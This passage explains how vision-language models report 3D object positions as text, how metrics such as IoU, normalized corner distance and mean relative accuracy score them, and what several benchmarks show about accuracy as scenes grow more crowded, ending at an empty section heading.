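# Why vision-language models misplace objects in crowded 3D scenes

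## How a vision-language model writes down 3D positions, and how its errors are scored

A vision-language model (VLM), such as Gemini, GPT or Claude, is an AI model that takes images and text and produces text. A user can give a VLM a picture of a kitchen table and ask where each object is, in metres from the camera, and it will reply with a list of coordinates. A robot needs these coordinates to grasp a cup, and an augmented-reality headset needs them to put a virtual object on a real shelf.

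Users and researchers often report that vision-language models (VLMs) place objects less accurately in dense scenes, meaning scenes with many objects in view. There are four main explanations. A single picture may not contain enough information about distance. The model may assign one object's position to another. The usual training penalty depends on the text of a number and not on how far off the number is. And the model has no explicit 3D map of the scene to consult. Each explanation suggests a different fix, so it matters which one is right. It also matters whether errors really do rise with the number of objects, because some scoring methods show a rise even when accuracy per object stays the same, and others miss a real one.

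### From a picture to a line of text

*How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of spatial reasoning in these models, describes the common design as three components in a row. A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns them into vectors, lists of numbers that represent what the patches show. A projection module converts these vectors to the size that the language model works with, and the results are called visual tokens. The language model then reads the visual tokens and the words of the question as one sequence and produces its answer one token at a time, with each token depending on everything before it.

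The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a widely used model family in which a small two-layer network merges each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into a single visual token. If a patch is 16 pixels on a side, each token covers 32 × 32 pixels, and a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel photograph becomes 1,024 tokens. That is fairly coarse for a small object, but it isn't a hard limit on precision, because the encoder mixes information between patches and Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three levels of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model.

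The answer might read "mug: 0.40, 0.10, 2.00". The model generates the digits one or a few at a time, the same way it generates words. No component checks that 0.40 matches the mug's position in the image.

### The camera frame and the pinhole relation

Three coordinates specify a mug's position only if the origin and the directions of the axes are agreed. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) includes a prompt that states the usual convention, in which the camera is the origin, X points right, Y points down and Z points forward, all in metres. Z is the depth, the object's distance from the camera along the viewing axis. For objects away from the centre of the image, depth is slightly less than the straight-line distance (2.00 m against 2.04 m for the mug).

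To get from pixels to metres one also needs the camera intrinsics. These are the focal length f, which in this context has pixels as its unit, and the image centre (cx, cy). Light travels in straight lines, so similar triangles put a point at (X, Y, Z) exactly f·X/Z pixels to the right of the image centre and f·Y/Z pixels below it. Turning this around gives the pinhole relation for an object at pixel (u, v):

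X = (u − cx) · Z / f

Y = (v − cy) · Z / f

Suppose f is 1,000 pixels and the mug appears 200 pixels right of centre and 50 pixels below it, at a depth of 2 m. Then X = 200 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.40 m and Y = 50 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.10 m, which is the answer above. By the same relation, a mug 8 cm wide covers 40 pixels at that depth, so it is not much wider than one visual token.

If the model overestimates the depth by 10% and gets everything else right, Z = 2.20 and the relation gives X = 0.44 and Y = 0.11. The point still falls on the same pixel, so an overlay on the photograph would look correct, but the mug is about 20 cm out of place. A 10-pixel error at the correct depth would move it only 2 cm. *BOP-Refer* (Hodan, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tested 17 VLMs, found this pattern in the strongest models, whose boxes usually lay in the right direction but at the wrong distance.

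The intrinsics are easy to get wrong. If software shrinks a photograph to half its width before the model receives it, the mug lies 100 pixels from the centre instead of 200, and anyone who still uses f = 1,000 will get X = 0.20. The interface to Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scales images down to roughly 1.15 megapixels, so Hodan and colleagues had to map its image boxes back to the original size. Training photographs also come from many different cameras, so the Qwen team converted its 3D training examples to one "virtual" camera. When Hodan and colleagues undid such a conversion on Qwen's answers, the scores got worse, so they read the numbers as ordinary metres.

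### Ways of giving a position

Grounding is the task of locating the object that a phrase refers to. Most work on it asks for a 3D box, because a centre point leaves out the object's size and orientation. The usual box has nine numbers, three each for the centre, size and rotation angles. Qwen3-VL was trained on such boxes written as JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Of the five model families that Hodan and colleagues tested, only Gemini and Qwen document a 3D box format.

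The convention for the nine numbers varies between models, and a scoring program will mark a correct answer wrong if it is written in the wrong convention. Seed1.5-VL's prompt specifies the angles in the order pitch, yaw, roll and divided by 180 degrees, so that they run from −1 to 1. The prompt for *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a model for driving, puts roll first and supplies the intrinsics in the same line as the request. A sample output in *3D-Aware VLMs with Implicit and Explicit Geometries* (2026) gives a socket an angle of −3.11, which appears to be in radians, and its positions are relative to the camera at the first frame of a video.

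Evaluators therefore interpret the answers leniently. Hodan and colleagues treat a box as metres if its centre coordinates are all below 20 and as millimetres otherwise, and they fill in zeros for missing angles. They also put five text-only worked examples in the prompt, which raised the share of readable answers from about 75% to 97% for one model. Any answer that remains unreadable counts as no detection. Answer length may matter too, since thirty boxes take 270 numbers plus labels and every evaluation caps output. In *BOP-Refer*, long reasoning used up the cap for some models, but most of its questions ask about a single object, so long lists of boxes were not the cause there.

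Other designs avoid writing coordinates as text. In one, an object detector proposes a set of 3D boxes and the language model picks the one that fits the phrase. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2026), who compare these designs in *Qwen-3D*, point out that the model cannot pick an object the detector never proposed. In another design, the language model emits a special token, and a small extra network called a head turns that token's vector into geometry. A regression head outputs the coordinates directly as continuous quantities. Lin and colleagues think one token carries too little information for this, and their own system passes all the visual tokens to a decoder that marks out each object's points.

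One objection to text output is that a 3D scene has no natural origin, so the same chair has different coordinates in every scan. This seems right for rooms scanned from many viewpoints, but the objection is much weaker for a single photograph, where the camera supplies the origin. For single photographs, the stronger objection is that digits fit geometry badly during training.

### Scoring one object

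The plainest score is the coordinate error, the straight-line distance between an object's predicted and true 3D centre:

error = √( (X̂ − X)² + (Ŷ − Y)² + (Ẑ − Z)² )

The hats mark predicted values. For the mug at (0.44, 0.11, 2.20), the error is 0.20 m. An error in metres is easy to picture, but you can't tell from the number alone how serious it is. An error of 20 cm is far too large for a gripper reaching for a mug but small for a car on a road.

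Intersection over union (IoU) depends on the object's size as well as the position error. It is the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total volume they cover, so identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. If the true box is a cube of side s and the predicted box has the right size and orientation but is shifted by D along one edge, IoU equals (s − D)/(s + D) until D reaches s. For any larger shift, it is 0.

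That flat zero is awkward when most predictions miss, and Hodan and colleagues introduced the normalized corner distance (NCD) to deal with it. It averages the distance between matching corners of the two boxes and divides by the diagonal d of the true box:

NCD = (1 / 8d) · Σ ‖ĉᵢ − cᵢ‖, with the sum over the eight corners

A value of 1 means that the corners are off by one diagonal on average. The complete definition takes the smallest value over the 24 ways of labelling a box's corners and over the object's own symmetries, because a can turned about its axis still fills the same space. Of the benchmark's 225 objects, 78 have such a symmetry. *Open Vocabulary Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2024) uses an earlier corner score, the normalized Hungarian distance, which pairs the corners to give the smallest total distance. Hodan and colleagues found the two scores nearly equal on random boxes,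 with a median difference below 0.001, but the older score does not account for symmetry.

The formulas give these values for a mug-sized cube and an armchair-sized cube when the predicted box shifts along one edge.

| True object | Slip | IoU | NCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm cube | 5 cm | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 8 cm cube | 10 cm | 0 | 0.72 |
| 8 cm cube | 20 cm | 0 | 1.44 |
| 80 cm cube | 5 cm | 0.88 | 0.04 |
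| 80 cm cube | 10 cm | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| 80 cm cube | 20 cm | 0.60 | 0.14 |

Many benchmarks ask for a single distance, size or count instead of a position, and they usually score the answer by mean relative accuracy (MRA). *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MRA for VSI-Bench, a set of more than 5,000 questions about videos of indoor spaces. The relative error is |ŷ − y| / y, where ŷ is the model's answer and y is the true value. It is compared with ten tolerances, from 50% down to 5% in steps of five percentage points, and the score is the fraction of tolerances that the answer meets. If the true distance is 2.00 m and the model answers 2.24 m, the error is 12%, which is within eight of the ten tolerances, so the answer scores 0.8.

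*QuantiPhy* (2025), a benchmark of physical reasoning, argues that this score tolerates noise and ambiguity in the video better than a plain average of relative errors does. An absurd answer, such as 200 m for a table, also scores zero instead of dominating the average. VSI-Bench requires the error to be below the tolerance, while *RSLiveBench-UAV* (2026), which covers aerial images, also accepts an error equal to it. A count of 17 where the truth is 20 therefore scores 0.7 on VSI-Bench and 0.8 on *RSLiveBench-UAV*.

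MRA does not suit coordinates themselves. An object near the middle of the picture has an X close to zero, so predicting 4 cm when the true value is 2 cm is a relative error of 100%, even though the mistake is harmless. When the true value is exactly zero, the formula divides by zero.

### Scoring a whole scene

With several objects in the picture, an evaluator must first decide which prediction goes with which object, and the rule used can affect the results more than the choice of model. One rule is to match by name, so a prediction labeled "mug" goes with the true mug. Another is to match each prediction to the nearest true object. A third is to find the one-to-one pairing with the best total score, which the Hungarian algorithm does efficiently.

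Average precision (AP), the standard score in object detection, has its own matching rule. The evaluator sorts the predictions by confidence and, in that order, matches each one to the best true object that is still free and close enough to pass a threshold. A prediction with no match is a false alarm. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) gives precision as hits divided by the sum of hits and false alarms, and recall as hits divided by the sum of hits and misses. Both change as the evaluator moves down the sorted list, and AP is precision averaged over all levels of recall.

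Suppose there are three objects and a model makes four predictions, which are, in order, a hit, a false alarm, a hit and a hit. Precision is 1 for the first third of recall and 0.75 for the rest, because the standard method gives each recall level the highest precision reached at that level or any higher one. Average precision (AP) is about 0.83. If the model leaves out the last prediction, it misses the third object and AP drops to about 0.56, so AP does penalize misses.

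Benchmarks then average AP over several thresholds, and usually over object categories as well, to get mean average precision (mAP). A common choice is IoU from 0.05 to 0.50 in steps of 0.05. The driving dataset *nuScenes* (2019) instead uses the distance between centres on the ground plane, with thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, because pedestrians and bicycles have such small footprints that a slight shift can reduce their IoU to zero. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) adds that using centre distance separates finding an object from estimating its exact extent. *BOP-Refer* reports AP separately for IoU and NCD, with NCD thresholds from 0.2 to 2.0.

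VLMs list boxes as text without confidences, so Hodan and colleagues rank the boxes by their order in the list, with the first ranked highest. This raised every VLM's NCD-based score by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points compared with treating all the boxes as equal, so the models tend to put their more reliable boxes first.

A more serious problem is that AP, as detection benchmarks normally compute it, requires the right label as well as the right place. *OV3D-Bench* (Gladkova, Peri and colleagues, 2026) tested seven specialist 3D detectors and also reported class-agnostic recall, the share of true boxes that some prediction overlaps with an IoU of at least 0.15, whatever its label. On the driving dataset Argoverse 2, two of the detectors had almost the same recall, 0.286 and 0.279, but their mAP was 11.10 and 2.26. The difference in mAP came mostly from the labels, so mAP alone would wrongly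 suggest that one detector was far worse at finding objects in space.

### How scoring can create or hide a trend

Suppose a mug is at (0.40, 0.10, 2.00) and a bowl is at (−0.40, 0.10, 2.00), and the model returns both positions exactly but swaps the names. If predictions are matched to objects by name, each object has a coordinate error of 0.80 m. If they are matched to the nearest object, each has an error of zero. The first figure matters for a robot told to fetch the mug, while the second helps show whether the model can measure space. If a study reports only one of them, readers cannot distinguish mixed-up objects from bad geometry.

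Nearest matching has a worse flaw, which is that a model guessing at random gets a lower average error in denser scenes. If objects are scattered at random on a floor, one per square metre, a random guess lands on average about 0.5 m from the nearest object. With sixteen per square metre, the average falls to about 0.125 m. One-to-one matching reduces this effect but does not remove it.

Missed objects, the ones a model was asked for but gave no usable position, cause a different problem because mean coordinate error leaves them out. If a model returns all 10 objects in a sparse scene and only the 12 easiest in a scene of 30, each 10 cm off, its mean coordinate error is 10 cm in both scenes, although it missed 18 objects in the second. The translation error in *nuScenes* has this property by design, since it averages only over predictions within 2 m of a true object, and mAP measures detection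 separately.

Mean IoU can favor a method that finds fewer objects. *CubeSLAM* (2018) compared its method for fitting boxes to objects in photographs with an older one that found only about 200 objects on the same test set, a tenth as many. The older method had the higher mean IoU, but *CubeSLAM* scored higher when the comparison used only the images where the older method had found something. Mean relative accuracy is less prone to this problem, provided that unreadable answers stay in the average. *CORA* (2026), which runs the official VSI-Bench scoring code, and *RSLiveBench-UAV* both score such answers as zero.

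The objects also change as scenes become more crowded. If a test's crowded pictures show workbenches and its sparse ones show living rooms, IoU falls as the object count rises even when the error in metres stays the same, because a constant 10 cm error scores 0.78 on the armchair and 0 on the mug in the table above. In street scenes, the problem is distance. An average labelled frame in *nuScenes* holds 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians, with some cars as far away as 80 m. A model with a constant 10% depth error is off by 1 m at 10 m and by 8 m at 80 m, which is beyond the loosest threshold. If the busier frames also contain a larger share of distant cars, the mean error rises with the object count even though the model is no worse at judging depth.

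*LabelAny3D* (2026) partly avoids this problem with a metric called Relative Layout AP, which rescales all the predicted boxes in an image by the single factor that best fits them to the true ones before scoring. A model whose only error is to make every distance and size 20% too large therefore scores perfectly. The benchmark uses this metric because its relative depths are thought to be more reliable than its absolute ones. The metric tests layout well but does not measure errors in absolute scale, so it should be reported alongside the ordinary score and cannot replace it.

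The list of category names in the prompt also affects the score. Many evaluations of 3D detectors prompt only with the categories present in the image, so the detector cannot report an absent one. Gladkova and colleagues compared this with prompting for every category in the dataset. For one detector, the easier protocol inflated the score by a factor of 1.1 on a dataset with 15 categories and 1.9 on one with 196. This protocol may therefore make scenes with many kinds of objects look easier than they are.

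On counting questions, though, MRA can rise as a scene gets more crowded, even when the model misses more objects. A model that reports 2 objects where there are 3 has a relative error of 33% and an MRA of 0.4. Missing one object of 30 gives an MRA of 1.0, and missing three of 30 gives 0.8.

Finally, some tests give credit only if every object in the scene is correct. Suppose that a model places each object correctly 95% of the time, regardless of how many there are, and that its mistakes are independent. The chance that all n are right is 0.95 to the power n:

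- 3 objects: 86%
- 10 objects: 60%
- 30 objects: 21%

The share of scenes in which a model places every object correctly can fall as scenes get more crowded, even if its accuracy on each object stays at 95%. Per-object accuracy is therefore the figure to compare across scene sizes. If a model gets everything right in 40% of scenes with 10 objects, the tenth root of 0.40 gives an accuracy of about 91% per object. This assumes that errors on different objects are independent, which is doubtful for positions estimated from a single photograph, because a wrong sense of scale can misplace every object at once. In the extreme case, where the objects in a scene are either all right or all wrong, the all-correct score stays at 95% whether the scene holds three objects or thirty.

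## What benchmarks show as objects are added to a scene

Whether errors rise with the number of objects depends partly on which objects you count. Suppose a kitchen table holds 30 objects, including five mugs, and a user asks for the positions of the two mugs nearest the sink. Here 30 objects are in view, two are in the question, and the other three mugs are look-alikes that a model could mistake for the right ones. Any of these numbers can grow while the others stay the same. Reports that VLMs do badly in dense scenes refer to the number of objects in view, but many tests labelled "multi-object" change only the number of objects in the question.

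As objects are added to a real scene, they start to hide one another. Each one also covers fewer pixels, because the photographer steps back to fit them all in and some are farther away. If the user wants every position, the answer gets longer too. A test that lets all of this vary at once can show that dense scenes are harder, but not that the number of objects is the reason.

### Kinds of question

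Relations such as "left of" or "closer to the camera" are the easiest answers to mark. *3DSRBench* (Ma, Chen and colleagues) contains 2,772 questions of this kind, written by hand and mostly about ordinary photographs. A model gets credit for a question only if it picks the right option in every order the options are shown. *Spatial457* (Wang, Ma and colleagues) contains 1,000 rendered images of vehicles and seven types of generated question about them, from the colour of one bus to whether a wagon would hit something if it drove forward. In *CVT-Bench* (Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026), a model sees only one view of a scene and must say how two objects would be arranged if the camera moved around it, for example by 90 degrees.

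VSI-Bench, for which Yang and colleagues introduced mean relative accuracy, has eight kinds of question about 288 videos of real rooms. Four have numerical answers, which are closer to coordinates than multiple-choice answers are. These cover the number of objects of a given type, the size of an object, the size of the room and the distance between two objects. The other four are multiple choice and cover relative distance, relative direction, route planning and the order in which objects appear.

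Yang and colleagues also had a model mark the centre of each object on a 10 × 10 grid of the room. They counted the distance between two objects on the model's grid as correct if it was within one cell of the true distance. About 64% of distances between neighbouring objects were correct, and the share fell as objects got farther apart. This part of VSI-Bench is the most like a request for coordinates, but in a room 5 m wide each cell is 50 cm across, so the test would miss a 20 cm error. The results are also grouped by distance, not by number of objects, and larger rooms tend to have both longer distances and more objects.

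*InfiniBench* (Wang, Xue and Gao, 2025) generates its own scenes, which gives researchers the control they need to study the number of objects directly. It reuses three question types from VSI-Bench. Among these benchmarks, only *BOP-Refer* (Hodan and colleagues) has VLMs predict full 3D boxes.

| Benchmark | Answer | Number that varies | VLMs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *3DSRBench* | relation | none on purpose | 2023 to early 2025 |
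| *Spatial457* | attribute, count or relation | objects asked about | 2023 to 2024 |
| VSI-Bench | distance, size, count, relation or order | none on purpose | 2024 |
| *InfiniBench* | size or distance, count, order | objects in view, irrelevant objects | 2024 to 2025 |
| *CVT-Bench* | relation | objects in view, scenes in one prompt | 2025 to 2026 |
| *BOP-Refer* | 3D box | objects asked about (results split afterwards) | 2025 to 2026 |

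### More objects in view

Crowded rooms are hard to generate because the objects have to fit without colliding. In *InfiniBench*, a language model turns a written description into constraints, such as three monitors standing on a desk, and an optimizer looks for a layout that meets them. If it finds none, the language model revises the constraints. The optimizer can move a table and its chairs as one cluster, which makes denser layouts possible. An older generator, Infinigen, scored 0.92 for matching the requested scene when there were few objects and 0.64 when there were many. InfiniBench's generator scored 0.98 in both cases.

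The program then plans a camera path and renders a video. For each object in the question, it samples several viewpoints and picks one with an unobstructed view. This is a useful control because added clutter should rarely hide these objects, and the camera gets close to them however full the room is.

In one of two tests, Wang and colleagues varied the number of objects in the scene from 5 to 50. They report that all five models did markedly worse with more objects, with Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) and Cambrian-S-7B (2025) holding up best. The main text gives no figures for this test, so the size of the decline is unclear. Wang and colleagues suspect double counting, since the same chair can appear several times in a video, and the models did tend to overcount. If they are right, much of the decline comes from the video format and would not occur with a single photograph.

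The other test kept the objects in the question the same and changed only the number of irrelevant objects. The table gives the scores for low, medium and high numbers of irrelevant objects. The scores for measuring and counting are mean relative accuracy, and the scores for order of appearance are the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

| Task and level of clutter | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | GPT-5 (2025) | LLaVA-Video-7B (2024) | InternVL3.5-8B (2025) | Cambrian-S-7B (2025) |
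|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring, low | 69.2 | 45.8 | 47.2 | 48.4 | 57.2 |
| Measuring, medium | 68.9 | 41.2 | 45.2 | 48.2 | 57.0 |
| Measuring, high | 66.4 | 41.3 | 45.0 | 47.8 | 56.9 |
| Counting, low | 70.6 | 57.3 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 69.1 |
| Counting, medium | 67.2 | 55.5 | 56.1 | 52.9 | 71.3 |
| Counting, high | 66.9 | 54.1 | 54.2 | 52.1 | 65.4 |
| Order of appearance, low | 87.9 | 47.8 | 50.2 | 79.8 | 85.1 |
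| Order of appearance, medium | 70.1 | 31.3 | 36.2 | 64.9 | 72.4 |
| Order of appearance, high | 56.2 | 26.7 | 29.2 | 47.0 | 49.2 |

Between the low and high levels, the five models lose an average of 2.1 points on measuring and 2.7 on counting, but 28.5 on order of appearance. Wang and colleagues describe the overall effect as slight, which is fair for measuring and counting but not for order of appearance, where GPT-5 gets only about a quarter of its answers right at the high level.

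Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 2.8 points of mean relative accuracy on measuring. Ten points correspond to five percentage points of relative error, so its error grew by about 1.4 percentage points, or about 3 cm on a length of 2 m.

The sharp fall in the order scores is weak evidence about positions. The order questions require a model to remember when three objects first came into view among many others, a task that doesn't arise with a single photograph. The flat measuring scores are also weaker evidence about positions than they seem. A typical question asks for an object's height, and a model can get a chair's height roughly right by knowing how tall chairs usually are. Its estimate of where the chair stands could get worse without changing the score.

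Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and concluded that the losses probably came from picking the wrong object. Their questions identify an object by its material and neighbours, so an "irrelevant" object that fits part of the description is a look-alike. The three levels don't separate look-alikes from other clutter, so the test can't show which caused the losses.

Camera height affected counting more than clutter did. When Wang and colleagues raised the camera from 1 m to 2.5 m, GPT-5's counting score rose from 55.5 to 69.1, whereas going from the fewest to the most irrelevant objects had lowered it by only 3.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10.2 points from the higher view. Measuring scores barely changed for any model. Furniture blocks less of the view from a higher camera, which suggests that counting suffers more from a layout that is hard to see than from the number of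 objects in the room.

### More objects or more scenes

*CVT-Bench* has both sparse and dense scenes, and its prompts contain either one scene or many. Half of its 100 synthetic scenes began with 3 to 5 objects and half with 7 to 10, all simple solids on a tabletop. For the final questions, Vellamcheti and colleagues excluded objects too hidden to identify, which left 2 to 5 objects in sparse scenes and 6 to 10 in dense ones. Another 100 scenes come from scans of real rooms. Each object has a numbered tag, which largely removes the problem of working out which object a question means.

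Vellamcheti and colleagues compared sparse and dense scenes for five models from late 2025 and early 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and two versions of Qwen 3.5. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall over the relations that a model names. Density had modest and uneven effects, and questions about partly hidden objects gave similarly modest differences. By contrast, asking about an imagined viewpoint instead of the one in the picture lowered scores by 16.6 points on average in the synthetic scenes. So for relations between clearly tagged objects, going from about 4 objects to about 8 changes scores little. But even ten objects is few compared with a real kitchen counter, which may have three times that.

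Putting several scenes in one prompt had a much larger effect. Most models received 20 scenes at once, each followed by its own questions. Average F1 fell from 82.1 to 61.3 on the synthetic scenes and from 73.7 to 53.9 on the real ones. Synthetic scenes average about six objects, so a 20-scene prompt contains over 120. The drop may not be due to object count alone, because the prompt also contains about 1,100 questions, and all the answers have to fit in a single response. GPT-5.2 repeatedly ran out of room with 20 scenes, so Vellamcheti and colleagues gave it ten. Its F1 fell by only 2.6 points on the synthetic scenes and 1.5 on the real ones, but this is not a clean comparison because both the model and the number of scenes differ.

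The answers also became less consistent with one another. Vellamcheti and colleagues checked whether any single arrangement of objects could satisfy all of a model's answers about a scene. If a model puts A left of B, B left of C and C left of A, all from the same viewpoint, no arrangement can. They turned each relation into an inequality on the objects' coordinates and checked for a solution with a standard solver. For the synthetic scenes, the share with a possible arrangement fell from 46.3% to 11.4% when other scenes were in the prompt. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from images, it fell from 97% to 1%.

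This score is all-or-nothing, so one bad answer in about 60 can make a whole scene fail. The researchers therefore compared outputs with the same number of errors and the same number of stated relations. The share was still 16.3 points lower for the synthetic scenes and 18.9 points lower for the real ones. They also computed the largest fraction of the stated relations that could all be true at once, and for the synthetic scenes that fell much less, from 89.4% to 74.7%. So the models' answers to crowded prompts contained more than an occasional inconsistency, but most of the answers could still be true together.

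To find out why the other scenes hurt performance, Vellamcheti and colleagues replaced them with meaningless text of the same length in one version. In another, they kept the scenes but asked only simple questions about them, such as an object's colour. These are the F1 scores on 15 matched scenes, using images.

| Rest of the prompt | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Qwen 3.5, open weights (2026) |
|---|---|---|
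| nothing | 95.5 | 70.0 |
| 19 scenes, spatial questions | 69.5 | 55.2 |
| 19 scenes, simple questions | 67.7 | 65.7 |
| irrelevant text | 88.3 | 73.5 |

Length alone is not the main problem, because the irrelevant text did little harm. Vellamcheti and colleagues blame competition between spatial problems, and Qwen's scores fit that explanation, since it recovered most of its loss when the other questions were simple. Gemini's scores do not fit it, because Gemini did just as badly when the other scenes had only simple questions. Its loss may come from having many other pictures in the prompt or from having to write hundreds of other answers. The estimate is rough because it is based on 15 scenes, and the interval for Gemini's change runs from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 9.

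This result is for 20 unrelated scenes rather than one dense scene. In a single photograph of 120 objects, the objects share a camera, a scale and a floor, which should help a model keep them consistent. The result still matters for anyone who batches many images into one request to save money.

### More objects in the question

Accuracy falls when a question involves several objects instead of one, although the benchmarks that show this also change the kind of reasoning required. In *Spatial457*, a level 1 question might ask for the colour of a bus, and a level 2 question might ask whether anything else in the picture is the same colour. Between the two levels, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 62.9% for GPT-4o (2024), from 73.3% to 62.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) and from 68.2% to 57.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024). Human accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 86.8%. Weaker models such as LLaVA-NeXT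 (2024) scored about 50% at both levels.

The pictures are no more crowded at level 2 than at level 1, so crowding doesn't explain this fall of about 11 points. The fall can't be attributed only to the number of objects asked about either, because level 2 questions also require a comparison or a count. Neither level asks about position. Scores fell further on questions that did. GPT-4o got 56.1% on questions about left, right, front and behind in the picture, and 37.0% when it had to account for the direction an object was facing.

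The low "multi-object" scores in *3DSRBench* can also be misread as an effect of adding objects. GPT-4o scored 59.6% on location questions, such as which of two objects is closer to the camera, and 39.0% on multi-object ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash (late 2024) scored 68.9% and 41.5%, and people scored above 94% on both. Many multi-object questions depend on which way something is facing, which explains the gap at least as well as the extra objects do. The two models did even worse, at 21.6% and 32.2%, on orientation questions, some of which concern a single object, such as which side of it faces the camera. A guesser that keeps its answer when the options change order would score 45.0% on the multi-object questions, more than either model, so there was little room for extra objects to lower accuracy.

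Hodan and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the number of objects asked about, because the task is always to return a 3D box for whatever the phrase refers to, whether that is one object or several. Of the 1,400 test queries in *BOP-Refer*, 1,153 refer to one object and 247 to several. Three models from 2026 all had lower average precision, based on normalized corner distance, on the queries about several objects. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 61.9% for one object and 55.2% for several, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.6% and 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 40.2% and 37.2%.

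That fall is small but consistent, though it mostly disappears with the stricter score based on overlap between boxes. On that score, Gemini 4 Carbon dropped from 13.0% to 10.6%, but the other two models did slightly better on queries with several objects. The two groups also contain different pictures, because the researchers divided existing queries instead of adding objects to the same query. For 2D boxes, the number of objects made almost no difference to Gemini and Claude, and GPT-6 Astra did better with several, at 69.7% against 65.3%.

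One query from the set, which refers to all five objects on a blue surface, shows a typical failure. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each returned boxes for all five, but none of Claude's boxes overlapped its object in 3D, and GPT-6 Astra's best overlap was 0.04. Both models had found every object in the image, so the errors came from placing the boxes in 3D rather than from the longer list of objects.

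### Hidden, small and distant objects

Hodan and colleagues also sorted their queries by how much of the least visible target the camera can see. In 2D, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 77.7% when at least three quarters of the target's surface was visible and about 57% when less was. The correct 2D box covers the whole object, including the hidden part, so a model has to guess where the hidden edges are.

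Occlusion made no consistent difference to 3D scores. For each of the three models, the corner-distance score varied by at most 2.3 points between the most and least visible targets. On the overlap score, Gemini and Claude did slightly better on heavily hidden objects than on visible ones, but the heavily hidden group has only 50 queries and the results varied from run to run. Occlusion probably matters little because the 3D boxes are already so far off that a hidden edge adds little error. If models became much better at judging depth, occlusion might start to reduce their accuracy in dense scenes.

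Target size in the image had by far the strongest effect. Hodan and colleagues grouped the queries by the share of the image that the largest target covers. Gemini 4 Carbon's corner-distance score was 49.4% when the largest target covered less than 1% of the image and 73.6% when it covered more than 5%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 30.1 points higher in the second group than in the first, and GPT-6 Astra scored 28.2 points higher. In 2D, the difference was only 9 to 12 points.

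Part of this comes from the metric, which divides the error by the object's size. If a predicted box is perfect except for a distance error of 10.8 cm, the median for Claude Opus 5.5 on queries about one object, the normalized corner distance for a cube with 8 cm sides is 10.8 divided by the cube's diagonal of 13.9 cm, or 0.78. That meets seven of the ten thresholds between 0.2 and 2.0. For a cube with 4 cm sides, the distance is 1.56, which meets only three. The smaller cube therefore scores 40 points lower for the same error, so the metric alone could produce a gap as large as the one Hodan and colleagues found.

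Separating the metric's effect from a real loss of accuracy on small objects would require errors in centimetres for each size group, but Hodan and colleagues report them only for all queries combined.

Results on two industrial datasets in *BOP-Refer* are also evidence against clutter as the main cause. Both datasets show small, textureless parts in cluttered scenes, but Gemini 4 Carbon scored 2.3% on IPD and 71.1% on ITODD. The camera's distance barely varies in ITODD, and the model estimated it with a median error of 2%. It may have learned the distance from public data. Either way, clutter did not stop it from placing the parts once it had the distance about right.

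The effect of distance is harder to judge from these tests. It seems most likely to appear in street scenes and large halls, where crowded pictures contain more faraway objects, but most targets in *BOP-Refer* are between 50 and 100 cm from the camera. *InfiniBench* doesn't capture the effect either, because its camera travels to each object.

### Specialist 3D reconstruction

Programs built to reconstruct scenes are a useful comparison because they output geometry directly instead of writing a list of digits. *CoLa3D* (Cai, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that converts a single picture into one compact 3D representation of the whole scene, then splits it into separate objects. The paper tests the system on 50 scenes with 2 to 8 objects and another 50 with 9 to 20 visible objects, all from MetaScenes, a collection of 3D rooms.

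They compared it with several rival systems, four of which appear in both tests. The table shows two scores for individual objects. The F-score measures how closely the predicted and true surfaces match, and the overlap is the IoU of the 3D boxes. Higher is better for both.

| System | F-score, 2–8 objects | F-score, 9–20 | Overlap, 2–8 | Overlap, 9–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDI | 0.617 | 0.564 | 0.522 | 0.482 |
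| SceneGen | 0.630 | 0.595 | 0.543 | 0.525 |
| SAM 3D | 0.612 | 0.609 | 0.440 | 0.467 |
| 3D-Fixer | 0.514 | 0.524 | 0.449 | 0.461 |
| CoLa3D, outline given | 0.719 | 0.667 | 0.619 | 0.553 |
| CoLa3D, point given | 0.800 | 0.686 | 0.698 | 0.575 |
| CoLa3D, no hint | 0.778 | 0.624 | 0.663 | 0.523 |

The four rival systems used the same trained weights in both tests. SAM 3D and 3D-Fixer were about as accurate on the denser scenes as on the sparser ones, and MIDI and SceneGen lost only a few points. All four received the true outline of every object in the image, so they didn't have to find the objects before working out their shape and place.

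CoLa3D lost more. Its F-score fell by 7% when it was given each object's outline, by 14% when it was given one 3D point on each object, and by 20% when it had to find the objects itself. This suggests that objects are harder to separate in a dense scene, while the geometry of an object that is already marked is only a little harder to work out. Cai and colleagues also note that their coarse 3D grid can merge thin or tightly packed objects into one cell, which would reduce accuracy in dense scenes.

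The comparison has some weaknesses. The two sets contain different rooms. CoLa3D's two columns describe different versions of the system, because Cai and colleagues retrained it for the denser set, adding 100,000 scenes with up to 20 objects each and raising its output limit without hints from 8 objects to 20. The scorers also rescale and align the predicted shapes with the true ones before comparing them, which removes any error in overall scale. Such errors are a serious problem when a VLM gives positions in metres.

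### Error in metres

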